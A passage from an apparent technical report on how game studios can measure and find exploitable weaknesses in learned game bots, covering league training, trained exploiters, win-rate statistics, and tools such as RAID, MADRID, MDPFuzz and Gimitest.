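The averages differ by 14 points and the worst cases by 43, so most of the benefit is in the worst case, where a studio would want it. But the original AlphaStar may not have been as weak as the copy. At the speed Huang and colleagues report, the copy's ten days of training would be about 9.5 billion steps, or 5% of the original's training. Huang and colleagues' league also gave main exploiters at most 400 million steps before a reset, a tenth of AlphaStar's limit. If the copy used the same limit, its exploiters may have become less effective for the same reason as those in the *TStarBot-X* experiments.

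#### Twenty games against each professional

Huang and colleagues also invited three professionals to play ROA-Star 20 times each and look for its weaknesses, a test that AlphaStar's ladder games had not included. The games took place in two sessions a week apart, and the players could study recordings during the breaks. Two of the three chose to be paid more for wins than for losses.

ROA-Star drew 10–10 with two of the players and beat the third 12–8. The researchers reasonably conclude that nobody found a way to beat it continuously, but they also report that it had the advantage at the beginning and that its win rate dropped as the players learned more about it. If it started ahead and finished at 10–10, it must have lost most of the later games. Twenty games is also little practice compared with how much a keen player plays a commercial game. Still, these matches are stronger evidence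 about exploits than the ladder games, because the players knew what they were facing and had time to adapt.

The figures in the ROA-Star paper show a smaller saving than its claim of "orders of magnitude less resources than AlphaStar". Each of ROA-Star's four agents processed 11,000 steps a second, compared with 50,000 for each of AlphaStar's 12, and used slightly more CPU cores. In total, ROA-Star processed about a thirteenth as many steps, but it plays only one race on one map. Each agent still needed 64 data-centre GPUs for 50 days.

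### Leagues in commercial games

League training can produce an opponent for a commercial game, as it did with Shūkai, Tencent's bot in Naruto Mobile. Zhang and colleagues kept AlphaStar's three types of agent and its pattern of resets, but raised the win rate at which an agent adds a copy of itself to the league from 70% to 80%.

Shūkai's developers mainly changed AlphaStar's league by giving the league exploiters a different kind of network from the main agent and the main exploiter. They argue that agents built alike, as in AlphaStar, tend to explore the same things. Shūkai's league exploiters observe exactly which characters are fighting, so they quickly learn the best replies for the characters used in training. The main agent observes its opponent only through numbers such as health and the time until a skill is ready again.

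Zhang and colleagues report a 22% improvement in how efficiently the league used its practice games, and consistent strength across all the game's characters. Both results measure general ability, not how long a trick would keep working for a player who had found one.

#### What a smaller studio can copy

Few studios have Tencent's computing power. Sestini and colleagues at EA say that training superhuman agents with large networks is impractical for studios with limited resources. EA gets 120 samples a second from one development machine. At that rate, the 190 billion steps used to train one AlphaStar main agent would take 50 years. Football positioning is far simpler than StarCraft and needs far fewer steps, but a studio working at that speed still couldn't copy the league at anything like full size.

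Some parts of a league need very little computing power or storage. Choosing opponents by difficulty requires only saved copies of old networks and a record of which agents beat which. A network the size of EA's goalkeeper takes up little more than a megabyte, so 900 copies would fit on a memory stick. A league also adds no computation on the player's console, because only the finished main agent ships with the game.

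The exploiters are the expensive part of the league, and the *TStarBot-X* results suggest that a dozen undertrained ones would not be worth the money. A studio with a few machines would probably do better to train one exploiter properly, late in development, starting from a strong existing policy or from recorded human play. To exploit a goalkeeper, that bot would have to control a striker or a whole attack, which is likely to be harder to learn than goalkeeping. EA would have to build the attacking bot first, since its goalkeeper trained against hand-coded strikers.

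Time may be a tighter limit than hardware. Sestini and colleagues wanted a full training run to finish overnight, because a game in development can change every day. AlphaStar's league took 44 days to train. When StarCraft II's publisher changed the set of ladder maps a few weeks before the test, DeepMind did not retrain, and AlphaStar played only on the four maps that remained from the old set. A studio doesn't have that option when its own designers change the game.

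## Measuring how exploitable a bot is

A studio that can't train exploiters alongside its bot for weeks can still train a few against the finished version. The exploiters' win rates give a rough measure of how exploitable the bot is, and the studio can repeat the test whenever the bot changes.

### A test for a release candidate

Suppose a studio is about to ship a learned bot for a one-on-one fighting game. It could test the bot in four steps:

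1. Freeze the exact version it plans to ship, including the hand-written rules around the network and the difficulty settings.
2. Give the exploiters the same inputs and reaction limits as a human player.
3. Train several exploiters from different random seeds and starting points.
4. Freeze the exploiters too, and score them in fresh games.

Any difference between the tested bot and the shipped one weakens the result. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, tested a bot for Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. Before each move, the bot generates possible hands and decks for its opponent, up to 384 under the competition's time limit. The exploiters trained against versions that generated only 16 or 64, so the exploitability of the competition version remains unmeasured, as Rubin acknowledges.

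The limits on the exploiters keep the test relevant to real players. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to something on the screen, while software can react within a single frame. At 60 frames per second, the tester can imitate the human delay by giving the exploiter each observation 15 frames late. The exploiter should also press buttons no faster than a person could, and receive only information that a player can see or hear. Otherwise it may win through speed alone, and the studio will learn little about what its customers will do.

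A random seed sets the network's initial numbers and the random choices it makes during training. Attack results can vary greatly between seeds, as they did in You Shall Not Pass. Some attacks should start from random networks and others from networks first trained to imitate human players, because the two tend to find different exploits.

It also helps to train exploiters with different algorithms. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of systems with thousands of interacting agents, reports the best result from three exploiters, each trained with a different method. Several exploiters may still find the same trick. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in EA's ice hockey game.

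The test should cover every side or position that a player can take. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested a bot for the bluffing game Liar's Poker with a separate exploiter for each place in the bidding order. Some games have too many match-ups to cover. For example, *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates that players can build about 10¹³⁹ teams in competitive Pokémon. A studio with such a game can test only a sample of match-ups, and should record which ones it included.

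The tester has to use one set of games to choose an exploiter and a new set to score it, because luck tends to inflate the highest score in the first set. If five exploiters each have a true win rate of 50% and each play 200 games, the highest of their five scores will average about 54%.

The same problem arises within a single training run, since an exploiter's win rate goes up and down as it trains. One of Rubin's exploiters peaked at 97.0%, but its last five evaluations averaged 90.1%. A tester who wants to report the peak should save that version of the exploiter and evaluate it again.

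### How many games to play

Suppose the chosen exploiter wins 130 of 200 fresh games, or 65%. Luck could easily have moved that figure by several points. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.066

so the exploiter's true win rate probably lies between about 58% and 72%.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. At 1,000 games it is about three percentage points. Rubin needed 10,000 games to confirm that the search bot beat the card game's champion, because the bot won only 51.35%, with an interval from 50.37% to 52.33%. Studios rarely need that much precision to test for exploits, since they would respond the same way to win rates of 65% and 68%.

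The formula is no use if the exploiter never wins, because it then gives a margin of zero. (Rubin uses the Wilson interval, which copes better with results near 0% or 100%. For 130 wins in 200 games, it gives 58% to 71%.) A direct calculation works better here. Suppose the bot wins all 300 games. If its true loss rate were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The bot's loss rate against these opponents is therefore unlikely to be much above 1%. As a shortcut, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of games.

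The 1% limit applies only to the opponents in the test. Suppose the 300 games came from 30 playtesters who played ten games each. If one customer in 50 could find a reliable exploit, a random group of 30 would have a 55% chance of including no such person. For estimating what share of customers can find an exploit, the sample is 30 people rather than 300 games, and the limit is nearly 10%.

If five exploiters all fail, each new training run could still have up to a 45% chance of success by the same calculation, no matter how many games the first five played. This is a good reason to use spare computing time for more training runs instead of more games per exploiter.

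These formulas also assume that the games are independent. If neither network acts at random and every match begins the same way, 300 matches may be one match repeated 300 times. The tester can avoid this by varying the starting positions. Rubin also alternated which player moved first, and chose the settings, random seeds and number of games before running the official matches. A tester who stops as soon as the bot looks safe will tend to overestimate its safety.

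### Why the result is a lower bound

A trained exploiter only approximates the best response to a bot, so it can gain at most as much as the best response would. If σ̂ is the exploiter's policy and π is the bot's,

V(σ̂, π) − v ≤ max_σ V(σ, π) − v

The right-hand side is the bot's exploitability. In a fighting game that treats both sides alike, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. A true win rate of 65% makes the left-hand side 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, so the bot's exploitability is at least 0.30. To allow for luck, a cautious tester would use the bottom of the interval, 58%, which gives a lower bound of 0.16. The top of the interval is a limit only on this exploiter's win rate, and a better exploiter might win 95% of its games.

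If no exploiter wins, either the bot is robust or the search was too weak. Experiments in *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) show how hard it can be to tell which.

#### Learning a best response with search

The exploiter combines a trained network with search. Before each move, it explores possible continuations, choosing its own moves in the usual way but taking the victim's replies from the victim's actual policy. In games with hidden cards, it also estimates what the victim holds by calculating how likely the victim would have been to play as it did with each possible hand. It then searches mainly from the most likely hands. Training the network on the search results improves later searches.

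Timbers and colleagues first tried the method in games small enough for them to compute a bot's exact exploitability. In seven of these games, against bots that still had some weaknesses, the exploiter found between 95% and nearly 100% of the true exploitability.

They also compared it with local best response, an older method that searches only a short way ahead and judges positions by a hand-written rule. Against a bot that played two-player poker at random, the older method found about 65% of the available gain, while the new one found about 90%. A poor search can therefore make even a random bot look less exploitable than it is.

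The clearest warning came from Go, where researchers trained two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by self-play and searches before each move. The first learned to judge positions from the final results of games, and the second from its own estimates 25 steps later. An exploiter won about 20% of its games against the first and about 40% against the second. On that evidence alone, a developer might have considered either version fairly robust.

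The researchers then trained the exploiter in stages. It first faced a version of AlphaZero that used one simulation per move, then progressively stronger versions that used 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. This raised its win rate against full-strength AlphaZero to around 90%. AlphaZero had been just as vulnerable before, but the first exploiters learned little because they started against an opponent that was too strong.

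This result also casts some doubt on the comparison between the two versions. Timbers and colleagues point out that the version that learned from results was less exploitable but won only 23% of its games against the other, so a developer who chose by head-to-head strength would have picked the more exploitable one. But if a better training schedule can raise an exploiter's win rate by 50 points or more, a 20-point gap may partly reflect how well each exploiter happened to learn.

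Rubin's card game gives further evidence that playing strength and exploitability can differ. A bot with search and the champion, which doesn't search, were almost exactly even in direct play. Exploiters won 90.1% of their games against the champion but only 61.9% against a version of the search bot. (The search bot had different information about its opponent's cards in the two tests, so the comparison is not exact.)

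Few studios could use the method by Timbers and colleagues, because each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU chips just to play the games, and the search has to try out moves from any position, which commercial games rarely allow. But any studio can test its exploiters first, as they did. For example, a developer could run new exploiters against an old build with a known exploit and see whether they rediscover it. If they can't, their failure to find an exploit in the release candidate is only weak evidence that it has none.

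### The Minimax Exploiter

Most studios will need a cheaper exploiter. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, a project by researchers at McGill University and the publisher Ubisoft, speed up training by using the victim's own judgement of the match. A bot's action-value function, Q, estimates the future reward from each action. When the victim's best available action has a low value, the victim expects to do badly, which is usually good news for the exploiter. The researchers therefore give the exploiter this reward after each action:

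R′ = R − α · γ · (1 − d) · max Q_victim

R is the ordinary reward, and max Q_victim is the value the victim's network assigns to its best action in the new situation. The discount γ is close to 1. The flag d is 1 when the match ends and 0 before that, so the final result is not adjusted.

In the main experiment, a win was worth 10 points and the weight α was 0.01. The exploiter loses about 0.06 points if its attack leaves the victim's best action with a value of 6, but only 0.01 if that value is 1. These differences are small, but the exploiter gets this feedback after every action, whereas a plain exploiter gets none until the match ends.

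When the victim's value estimates predict a loss, they turn negative and the formula gives the exploiter a bonus, so the exploiter might prolong a winning match to collect more. The researchers prevent this by subtracting a constant that keeps the added term at or below zero.

The Minimax Exploiter resembles attacks that subtract the victim's reward, but it requires the victim's value network, which a player would not normally have. EA's method of training its goalkeeper produces such networks, and a studio that wants to use the Minimax Exploiter later should keep them.

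#### When the victim misjudges the match

The method is least reliable when the victim's estimates are wrong. In a Connect 4 experiment, the victim looked only three moves ahead. An exploiter that relied entirely on the victim's estimates fell to an average score of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. The Minimax Exploiter, which learned from actual results as well as the victim's estimates, learned much faster than a plain exploiter.

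Serious exploits often work because the victim misjudges its position. For example, the Minimax reward would have discouraged the looped-group attack on KataGo for most of the game. A studio would therefore be wise to train at least one exploiter on game results alone.

A simple hand-written reward can also work better. In the Atari game Boxing, an exploiter that earned a point for every punch learned faster than the Minimax Exploiter. The researchers attributed this to the game's rules, under which a player loses little by being hit and does well by attacking constantly.

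#### Results in For Honor

The main experiment used Ubisoft's For Honor, in which armoured fighters duel with swords and other weapons. Every fighter in the experiment was a Warden, a knight with a long sword. The bots received 160 numbers describing the fight and could choose an action every 100 milliseconds.

The researchers ran a small league with a main agent and one main exploiter. The exploiter joined the pool of opponents when it won 85% of its duels against a frozen copy of the main agent. The main agent then trained until it beat every opponent in the pool 85% of the time, and a new exploiter started from scratch. The researchers compared four types of exploiter: the Minimax Exploiter, a plain one, an aggressive one with extra reward for landing hits, and a defensive one with a penalty for being hit.

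In 24 hours, the league with the Minimax Exploiter produced 11 successful exploiters on each of three seeds. Leagues with the aggressive and defensive types produced nine on their best seeds, and the plain type did worse. Over 100 hours, the league with the Minimax Exploiter produced 16 and the league with the plain type produced 13.

Eleven exploiters in 24 hours is one every 2.2 hours, using one machine to run the game and two GPUs for training. A studio could afford that, but a finished bot would probably take longer to beat than these bots, which were still learning. If the first day of the 100-hour run matched the shorter runs, the next three days produced only five more exploiters.

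The researchers then ran 1,000 duels between each pair of final main agents, using the one from each league's best seed. The agent trained against Minimax Exploiters won 80% of its duels against the plain league's agent, 70% against the defensive league's and 66% against the aggressive league's. Bairamian and colleagues call it the most robust, but the duels measured its strength against three other bots. To measure exploitability, they would have needed to train new exploiters against each finished agent.

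These exploiters also had some unfair advantages over a person. One of their 160 inputs indicated whether they could parry, and they made a decision every 100 milliseconds, which allows faster reactions than most people have. But they couldn't walk freely and moved only by dodging or attacking. They may therefore have found some exploits that no player could perform and missed others that depend on footwork.

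### Exploiters in Street Fighter

Ding trained new exploiters against finished bots in Street Fighter II, in matches where both players controlled Ryu. Each bot observed the screen image, and its actions included ready-made special moves that a person would have to enter as a sequence of buttons. The experiment compared a bot trained only against the game's hand-coded opponent with bots trained against one another by five different methods.

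Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that builds up a pool of policies and uses game theory to choose opponents from it. The training algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in the pool against the others and record the win rates in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game and work out its Nash equilibrium, which gives the share of matches for each policy.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn in those shares.
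4. Add the new policy to the pool.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the pool contains only a policy that always plays rock. The best response is to play paper, so paper joins the pool. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the new pool is to play paper every time. The best response to that is scissors, which training adds next. The equilibrium of the full pool is an equal mixture of all three. No new policy can beat that mixture, so the process ends.

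Fictitious self-play, another of the five methods, gives every past policy the same share of matches. The remaining methods are league training and two variants of independent PPO. In both PPO variants, each bot trains only against its opponent's current policy. In the two-timescale variant, one bot also learns much more slowly than the other.

Ding took the highest-rated bots from each method, froze them and trained PPO exploiters against them until the exploiters stopped improving. The table gives results for bots on the left and right sides of the screen. An unexploitable bot would hold every exploiter to 50%.

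| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Highest rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded opponent only | not given | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale PPO | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
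| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The league and PSRO reduced exploitability only slightly. The largest reduction in the table is PSRO's on the right side, from 99% to 88%. On the left, PSRO's result was still 97%. The league's was 94%, with a spread of 5 points across three seeds, so its improvement over the starting bot could be mostly luck.

Ratings predicted exploitability poorly. On the left side, the league's best bot was rated 600 points above the best independent PPO bot, enough to win about 97% of matches between them. Yet exploiters beat the league's bot 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the PPO bot. On the right side, the league's bot was rated 339 points higher and was slightly more exploitable.

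The test may be a little unfair to PSRO, which aims for a mixture of policies that is hard to exploit, because Ding tested only one policy from the pool. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the full mixture has an exploitability of 0, while each policy in it loses every round to the right reply. Still, a studio that ships a single network needs to know how exploitable that network is.

People could also exploit the bots, beating them fairly consistently with simple strategies such as holding a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moments. *FightLadder* (2024), an earlier publication of the study, reports that both trained exploiters and people could beat bots from every method. None of these bots was superhuman, and the game's own hand-coded opponent beat most of the best ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about stronger bots, but its bots are closer to what many studios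 could build.

### What to report besides the win rate

When exploiters win an average of 88% or more of their games against every bot, win rates no longer distinguish the bots very well. A studio can learn more by recording how long exploiters take to succeed. It first needs to define a reliable exploit, such as one that wins at least 85% of fresh games. It can then measure how many training steps an exploiter needs to meet that standard, and what share of runs ever meet it.

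Timbers and colleagues compare two bots in a small poker game, one that always folded and one that played a rough approximation of the equilibrium. The two bots' exact exploitabilities were almost identical, at 1.00 and 1.01, but the exploiter took longer to learn to beat the second. In Rubin's card game, the exploiter reached a 90% win rate against the champion within 50 rounds of training, while exploiters facing the search bots did not reach that level in 250 rounds.

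The number of training steps an exploiter needs is a rough guide to how hard an exploit is to find, but it doesn't translate directly into human effort. A person might discover in one evening a trick that takes a network millions of steps, or never think of one that the network finds right away. The number of steps also depends on the algorithm and starting point, so a studio comparing two builds should use the same exploiter settings for each.

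To find out whether people can perform an exploit, the studio can show playtesters recordings of it, give them time to practise and count their wins. The sample should be reasonably large, because a tester who wins 14 games out of 20 has a 95% interval for their win rate of 48% to 85%, which doesn't show that the trick works more often than not. Before involving people, the studio can add small random errors to the exploiter's timing. If the exploiter's win rate falls sharply, the trick probably needs more precision than most players have.

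The studio should also record how often ordinary opponents beat the bot. If a typical opponent beats it in 60% of matches, an exploiter that wins 65% has found very little. Testing the exploiter against unrelated bots also helps to separate an exploit from general skill.

Finally, the studio can play each saved exploiter against the bot's other difficulty levels and against older and newer builds without further training. In one snapshot of Ding's league, a main exploiter beat all the saved older versions of the main agent most of the time. An exploit that works this widely is more serious than one that depends on a quirk of a single build. If a saved exploiter fails against a new build, a playtester should still try the same exploit by hand, since the frozen network can't adjust its timing or position as a person can.

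## Finding many different weaknesses before release

A studio that trains five exploiters against its bot may get the same exploit five times. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores best, so separate runs tend to end with the same trick, and weaker tricks stay hidden until the developers fix that one. The studio needs a varied list of weaknesses before release because thousands of players trying different things at once can find the weaker tricks too.

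Repeated training runs can keep finding the same weaknesses. In an EA study, Fuchs and colleagues trained a forward to score against the goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game EA SPORTS NHL 26, and repeated the training 20 times from different random seeds. Nine runs ended with a snapshot (a quick shot with little backswing) from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven ended with a backhand from the right. Each run took between 16 minutes and about two and a half hours, and all 20 together found only two weaknesses. To find a third, the developers would have had to repair the goalie and train again.

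### RAID: no reward for an old trick

In July 2026 the same researchers published Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), which trains attackers one after another and stops rewarding goals that resemble an earlier attacker's.

The attacker has the controls that a player has on a gamepad. Two sticks move the skater and the hockey stick, and five buttons trigger dekes, which are feints meant to draw the goalie out of position. The attacker can choose a new action only every fifth frame, and the software smooths its stick movements with a moving average. In the usual form of this average,

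new stick position = 0.2 × chosen position + 0.8 × previous position

If the attacker pushes a centred stick fully to the right, the stick gets 20% of the way there after one update and 67% after five. EA added these limits to rule out superhuman movement and reactions.

The limits probably work better for movement than for reactions. At 60 frames per second, an attacker that acts every fifth frame can respond within about 83 milliseconds, roughly a third of the time a person needs. Fuchs and colleagues do not mention any delay in its observations.

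#### The two-metre rule

When an attacker finishes training, the software lets it play until it has scored 100 goals. It records the average position of the shots and the most common type, such as a wrist shot or a backhand. These two facts define the attacker's strategy, which goes on a list. The next attacker starts with a new network and earns nothing for a goal that matches the list. A strategy z counts as new if, for every earlier strategy z′,

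type(z) ≠ type(z′) or distance(z, z′) > 2 m

For example, if the list contains a backhand from a spot to the right of the goal, a backhand from one metre further left earns no reward. A backhand from three metres away earns the full reward, and so does a wrist shot from the original spot.

More general methods measure how different two policies are with a network that is still learning, which can make training unstable. RAID instead uses a list that stays fixed while each attacker trains. The researchers chose a radius of 2 metres after feedback from the game's developers. Playtesters can understand this setting and change it to 4 metres without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. Before training starts, they can also add the designers' intended goals to the list, as well as exploits they know about but haven't fixed.

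Training stops when an attacker scores on 90% of its attempts or goes 50,000 steps without improving. If the attacker ends up scoring on fewer than 10% of its attempts, its strategy stays off the list, because the attacker may have got stuck and listing the strategy would prevent later attackers from finding a better version of the same shot.

#### What RAID found

The researchers ran RAID twice on one PC with a consumer graphics card. Training 10 attackers took 14 hours, and training 30 took 48 hours. The first 10 attackers in each run rediscovered both ordinary patterns and found eight more.

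New strategies became scarce after that. During the longer run, all of the first 10 attackers passed the 10% threshold, but only 9 of the next 20 did, and the last 11 attackers produced three new strategies. The best run length depends on the game and on how the tester defines a new strategy. If the definition used only position and not shot type, the attackers would probably run out of new strategies sooner.

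When the developers reviewed the results of RAID's first use, they matched six strategies to exploits that playtesters had already found in hours-long manual sessions. These exploits were still present because the experiment used an outdated build. EA has not disclosed the six exploits, to avoid helping players.

The six matches between RAID's exploits and the playtesters' are good evidence that RAID finds the kind of exploit that people find and can perform. But Fuchs and colleagues don't report how many exploits the playtesters had found in total, so the share that RAID missed is unknown. They also don't report any exploit that RAID found and the playtesters had missed, which would have been the strongest argument for using it.

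Some attackers scored without shooting. The software originally recorded a strategy only when the attacker took a shot, so it left out these goals until the researchers corrected it. They take this as a sign that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them.

The average position can also be misleading. One attacker shot from either of two places, depending on where it started, and took about a third of its shots from outside the 2-metre circle around the average. In a more extreme case, an attacker might score half its goals from each of two spots 6 metres apart. The average would then lie 3 metres from both, and the next attacker could earn full reward for the same shots. The researchers suggest grouping the shots into clusters first.

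#### What people still have to do

RAID can't distinguish an exploit from good play. A backhand that often beats the goalie may be a flaw or a shot that the designers want skilled players to learn. Someone who knows the game has to watch each strategy and decide which it is.

After a repair, a playtester has to try the exploit by hand, because neither running RAID again nor using saved attackers can prove that the repair worked. Each of the two RAID runs against the same goalie found a strategy that the other missed, so an exploit could disappear from a later run by chance.

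The paper calls the goalie "the game's AI" and doesn't describe it as a learned bot. The six exploits are therefore evidence about the testing method, but may not be evidence about the weaknesses of neural networks. RAID would work the same way whether or not the goalie is a learned bot, because the attacker learns only by playing.

This method would be harder to apply to an opponent that controls a whole team or army. In hockey, the place and type of the shot summarise an attack fairly well. But the creep pulling that beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot took many minutes and had no single decisive moment, so a tester would need another way to decide whether two such plans were the same.

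### MADRID: searching for bad situations

RAID starts every attack near the centre line and varies the plan, whereas *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (MADRID) varies the starting situation to look for positions that a bot plays badly. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) tried it on TiZero, a bot for the open-source simulator Google Research Football. TiZero had trained for 45 days, partly by self-play, and had beaten earlier methods by a wide margin. It controls a team's ten outfield players, and the simulator controls the goalkeeper.

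A situation consists of the positions of the 20 outfield players and the ball. It isn't enough to find situations in which TiZero concedes, because some positions are hopeless for anyone. MADRID therefore puts another policy in TiZero's place and compares the results:

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is the average result for the team named first, which gets 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if nobody scores within 128 steps (a full match lasts 3,000). For example, if the reference policy scores in three of four attempts and nobody scores in the other, its value is 0.75. If TiZero plays the same position against itself, scoring once and conceding once in four attempts, its value is 0. The regret is 0.75, so TiZero could clearly have played the position better.

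True regret would compare TiZero with perfect play, which nobody can calculate, so a reference policy gives only a lower bound. The researchers used 51 of them: 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and the simulator's three hand-coded bots. For each reference, they divided the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball was. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored situation and its reference policy.
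2. Move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Play the new situation several times and calculate the regret.
4. Store it in the cell for the ball's new position if that cell is empty or holds a situation with lower regret.

This is a quality-diversity search, which keeps the best result of each kind instead of the best overall. A disastrous position near one corner flag can't replace a moderately bad one in midfield, because the two belong to different cells.

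Building on stored situations was important, as a version that kept the grid but generated every new situation from scratch did about as well at first and then fell behind. On completely random situations, average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was generally better than the reference policies.

#### TiZero's mistakes

In about 90% of the situations that MADRID stored, a reference policy did better than TiZero, and in about 70% it scored against TiZero within the 128 steps. These figures don't measure how often TiZero plays badly in general, because MADRID searched for situations where it does. Luck has probably also inflated some of the scores, since each cell keeps its highest score from only four attempts.

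The recordings are more informative than the percentages. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gives the other side a free kick, while the reference policies avoided the pass and scored. It sometimes shot into its own goal for no apparent reason. It also shot from narrow angles when teammates were in better positions, whereas even the simulator's easy bot consistently passed to them.

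TiZero's players also sprint all the time, and they defend by blocking opponents instead of tackling them. In one situation, an opponent ran slowly with the ball past three defenders and scored. This finding is the closest to an exploit, because an attacker can slow down at any time. The own goals would help an opponent only if they could steer a match into the right position. Some of MADRID's positions may never arise in a real match, but a studio could reduce this problem by starting the search from recorded matches.

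Testing each new situation takes eight short episodes, four with the reference policy and four with TiZero, for a total of about 1,000 steps. At the 120 samples a second that EA gets from its football game, testing one situation in each of the 8,160 cells would take roughly 19 hours, and a useful search needs many tries per cell. With four reference policies instead of 51, testing one situation per cell would take about an hour and a half. The game must also let the tester place players anywhere, as EA's development build does for its training scenarios.

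### Fuzz testing

Programmers often look for faults in ordinary software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many slightly altered inputs until it crashes. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applies fuzzing to learned policies. It alters only the starting situation and then lets the policy act normally, so everything that follows could really happen.

A test counts as a failure only if something bad results, such as a collision. An experiment with a self-driving policy supports this rule. Researchers forced the simulated car to steer hard left or right in randomly chosen frames of ten-second drives. None of 1,000 drives ended in a collision when one frame in a hundred was altered, and only 11.5% did when half the frames were. By the same reasoning, a goalkeeper bot's strange twitch is an exploit only if it leads to a goal.

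MDPFuzz keeps a pool of starting situations and prefers to alter those where small changes have large effects:

sensitivity = |r − r′| / size of the change

Here r is the total reward from the original situation and r′ is the total after a small random change. If moving a striker by half a metre cuts a goalkeeper's total reward from 10 to 4, the sensitivity is 12. If it cuts the total only to 9, the sensitivity is 2, and the tool is one-sixth as likely to pick that situation. The tool adds an altered situation to the list of faults if it causes a failure. Otherwise, the tool returns it to the pool if the change lowered the reward or led to events unlike those in earlier tests. A statistical model estimates how unusual the events were.

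In 12-hour runs on five models, the tool found 598 failures, with more than 80 in each. The models drove cars, helped aircraft avoid collisions and played two simple research games. None was an opponent in a competitive game.

#### The replication study

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, checked these results and found serious bugs in the original code. In one task, the program stored a link to each starting situation instead of a copy. The situation changed as the test ran, so the pool filled up with final positions. After the bugs were fixed, a fuzzer without the check for unusual events found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of the four tasks.

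They then rewrote both programs from scratch and ran them on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests each. The plain fuzzer always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz, including 33% more in the driving task and 175% more in the aircraft task. The check for unusual events more than doubled the running time in every task except driving, where the simulator itself was slow. Trying 20 other combinations of settings didn't give MDPFuzz an advantage.

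Both fuzzers beat purely random testing in six of the seven tasks. The exception was Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game in which the policy failed from only about 0.5% of starting situations. Finished game bots may also fail rarely, so fuzzing may not find their failures any better than random testing does.

A hundred failures may all come from one weakness reached from slightly different positions, so a failure count can also overstate variety. When Mazouni and colleagues mapped the failures, those found by random testing were more widely spread in the driving task and in one of the research games, while those found by the fuzzers were concentrated in particular clusters. Such maps reduce many dimensions to two and can distort distances, but the results are a reason to run some random tests as well.

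*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses the lack of variety by treating policy testing as a quality-diversity search, the approach MADRID uses. It argues that varied faults are more useful for improving a model and give some idea of how much of the policy's behaviour the tests have covered.

### Gimitest

A studio that wants to try several of these methods would normally have to connect each one to its game separately. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that reduces this work. The tool wraps two functions that most research simulators provide: "reset", which starts a new episode, and "step", which carries out an action. Testers can insert their own code before or after either function, for example to move a player, add noise to an observation or record a result.

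The demonstrations use small research environments. In Connect Four, the researchers placed the first player's opening disc in each of the seven columns and let two trained policies finish the game. The second player always won after four of the openings and lost after the other three. Such losses are a serious problem if a bot always gives the same replies, because a person can then copy a winning game move for move.

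The tool also supports metamorphic testing, which checks whether a bot's results change sensibly when the situation changes. This is useful when nobody can say what the correct action is. In Cart Pole, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, Gross and colleagues found more than 100 cases in which the policy succeeded from a difficult start but failed from an easier one, with the pole closer to upright. A studio making a football game could look for shots that its goalkeeper saves at full power but concedes when the striker hits them more softly from the same place.

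Another demonstration uses the language model GPT-4 to write the tests. It reads the source code for Cart Pole, picks out quantities such as gravity and the length of the pole, and generates code that varies them. The researchers also used a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images to sort failures by their final frame. The language model never plays the game, so this method automates test writing rather than playtesting for exploits. Cart Pole is also far simpler than commercial games.

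Gimitest can't yet run tests in parallel, and its developers haven't studied how it works with simulators made by other companies. To use Gimitest, a commercial studio would need to give its game reset and step functions. Studios that already train bots inside their games have probably written similar functions.

### Human testers

Having people look for weaknesses remains the most direct way to find the ones people can exploit. In a 2019 study, Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained bots to play capture the flag in the shooter Quake III Arena, then asked two professional game testers to play repeatedly against a fixed pair of bots and look for weaknesses. After 12 hours of practice, the testers won only about a quarter of their games.

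The testers had time to learn the bots' habits, as did the professionals who played ROA-Star, Tencent's StarCraft II system. But there were only two testers, and their win rate doesn't show whether they won with a repeatable trick or by ordinary good play.

EA uses both its own testers and professional players to judge its learned football goalkeeper. Sestini and colleagues report its results in three of the hardest situations that experts identified. The goalkeeper had succeeded in 90% of the final training scenarios, but its success rates in these three situations were only 28%, 14% and 0%. Even a goalkeeper trained for the third situation would rarely succeed in it, but the first two results showed real weaknesses that the goalkeeper's high average had hidden.

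#### Turning discoveries into tests

When EA's testers find a problem, they turn it into an automatic test so that nobody has to find it again by hand. Each test specifies the starting positions, speeds and directions of the players and the ball, and a condition the goalkeeper must meet. In one test, a striker threatens the right post and the goalkeeper has to move towards it. In another, the goalkeeper is far from the goal and has to return. The suite now has 344 tests.

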